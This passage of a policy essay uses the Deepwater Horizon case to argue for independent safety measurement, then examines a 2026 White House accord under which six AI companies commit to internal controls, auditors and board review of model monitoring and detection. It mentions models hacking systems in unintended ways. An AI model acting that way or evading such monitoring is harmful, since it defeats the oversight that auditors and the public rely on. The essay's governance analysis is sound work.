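Independent data collection doesn't help if the collector uses the wrong measure. The Chemical Safety Board found that the health and safety indicators Transocean noted in its audit of the Deepwater Horizon were the overall and serious injury rates. Norway's petroleum regulator, which the board cites, found that companies had wrongly taken a fall in incidents as a sign that their defences were sound.

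Regulators can find problems that a company's own figures miss. In 2009 the UK's Health and Safety Executive inspected four of Transocean's North Sea rigs. It praised the training and the communication about incidents, but found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. The findings became public only because someone leaked the report to a trade union. Legal powers can be slow to take effect. Transocean did not cooperate with the Chemical Safety Board, and the Justice Department had to sue to enforce the board's subpoenas.

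The most sensible arrangement is probably for systems to record times automatically, an independent internal team to compile the page, and an outside firm to run the survey and check a sample of incidents. The outside firm should report to the board rather than to the managers whose teams it assesses. A regulator can then demand the underlying records if the figures look suspicious.

### The White House accord

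Six US companies have promised to introduce part of such an arrangement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to "self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

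The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House published dates that the companies had agreed to, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. As of 6 December, the commitments remained voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

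None of the four layers mentions safety culture, staff surveys or protection for people who raise concerns. The wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) covers the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend). It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires that models not hack systems in unintended ways. Auditors are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

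An auditor could interpret that broadly. Detection is of little use if an alert takes three weeks to reach someone who can stop a test, so time-to-escalation arguably falls within the auditor's task. So do unfinished corrective actions, because the accord requires companies to fix the problems they find. But an auditor could also confirm that every monitor works without asking any engineer whether she would dare to report what it shows. A company that wants the audit to cover culture can now add a confidential staff survey and a review of retaliation cases to the auditor's contract.
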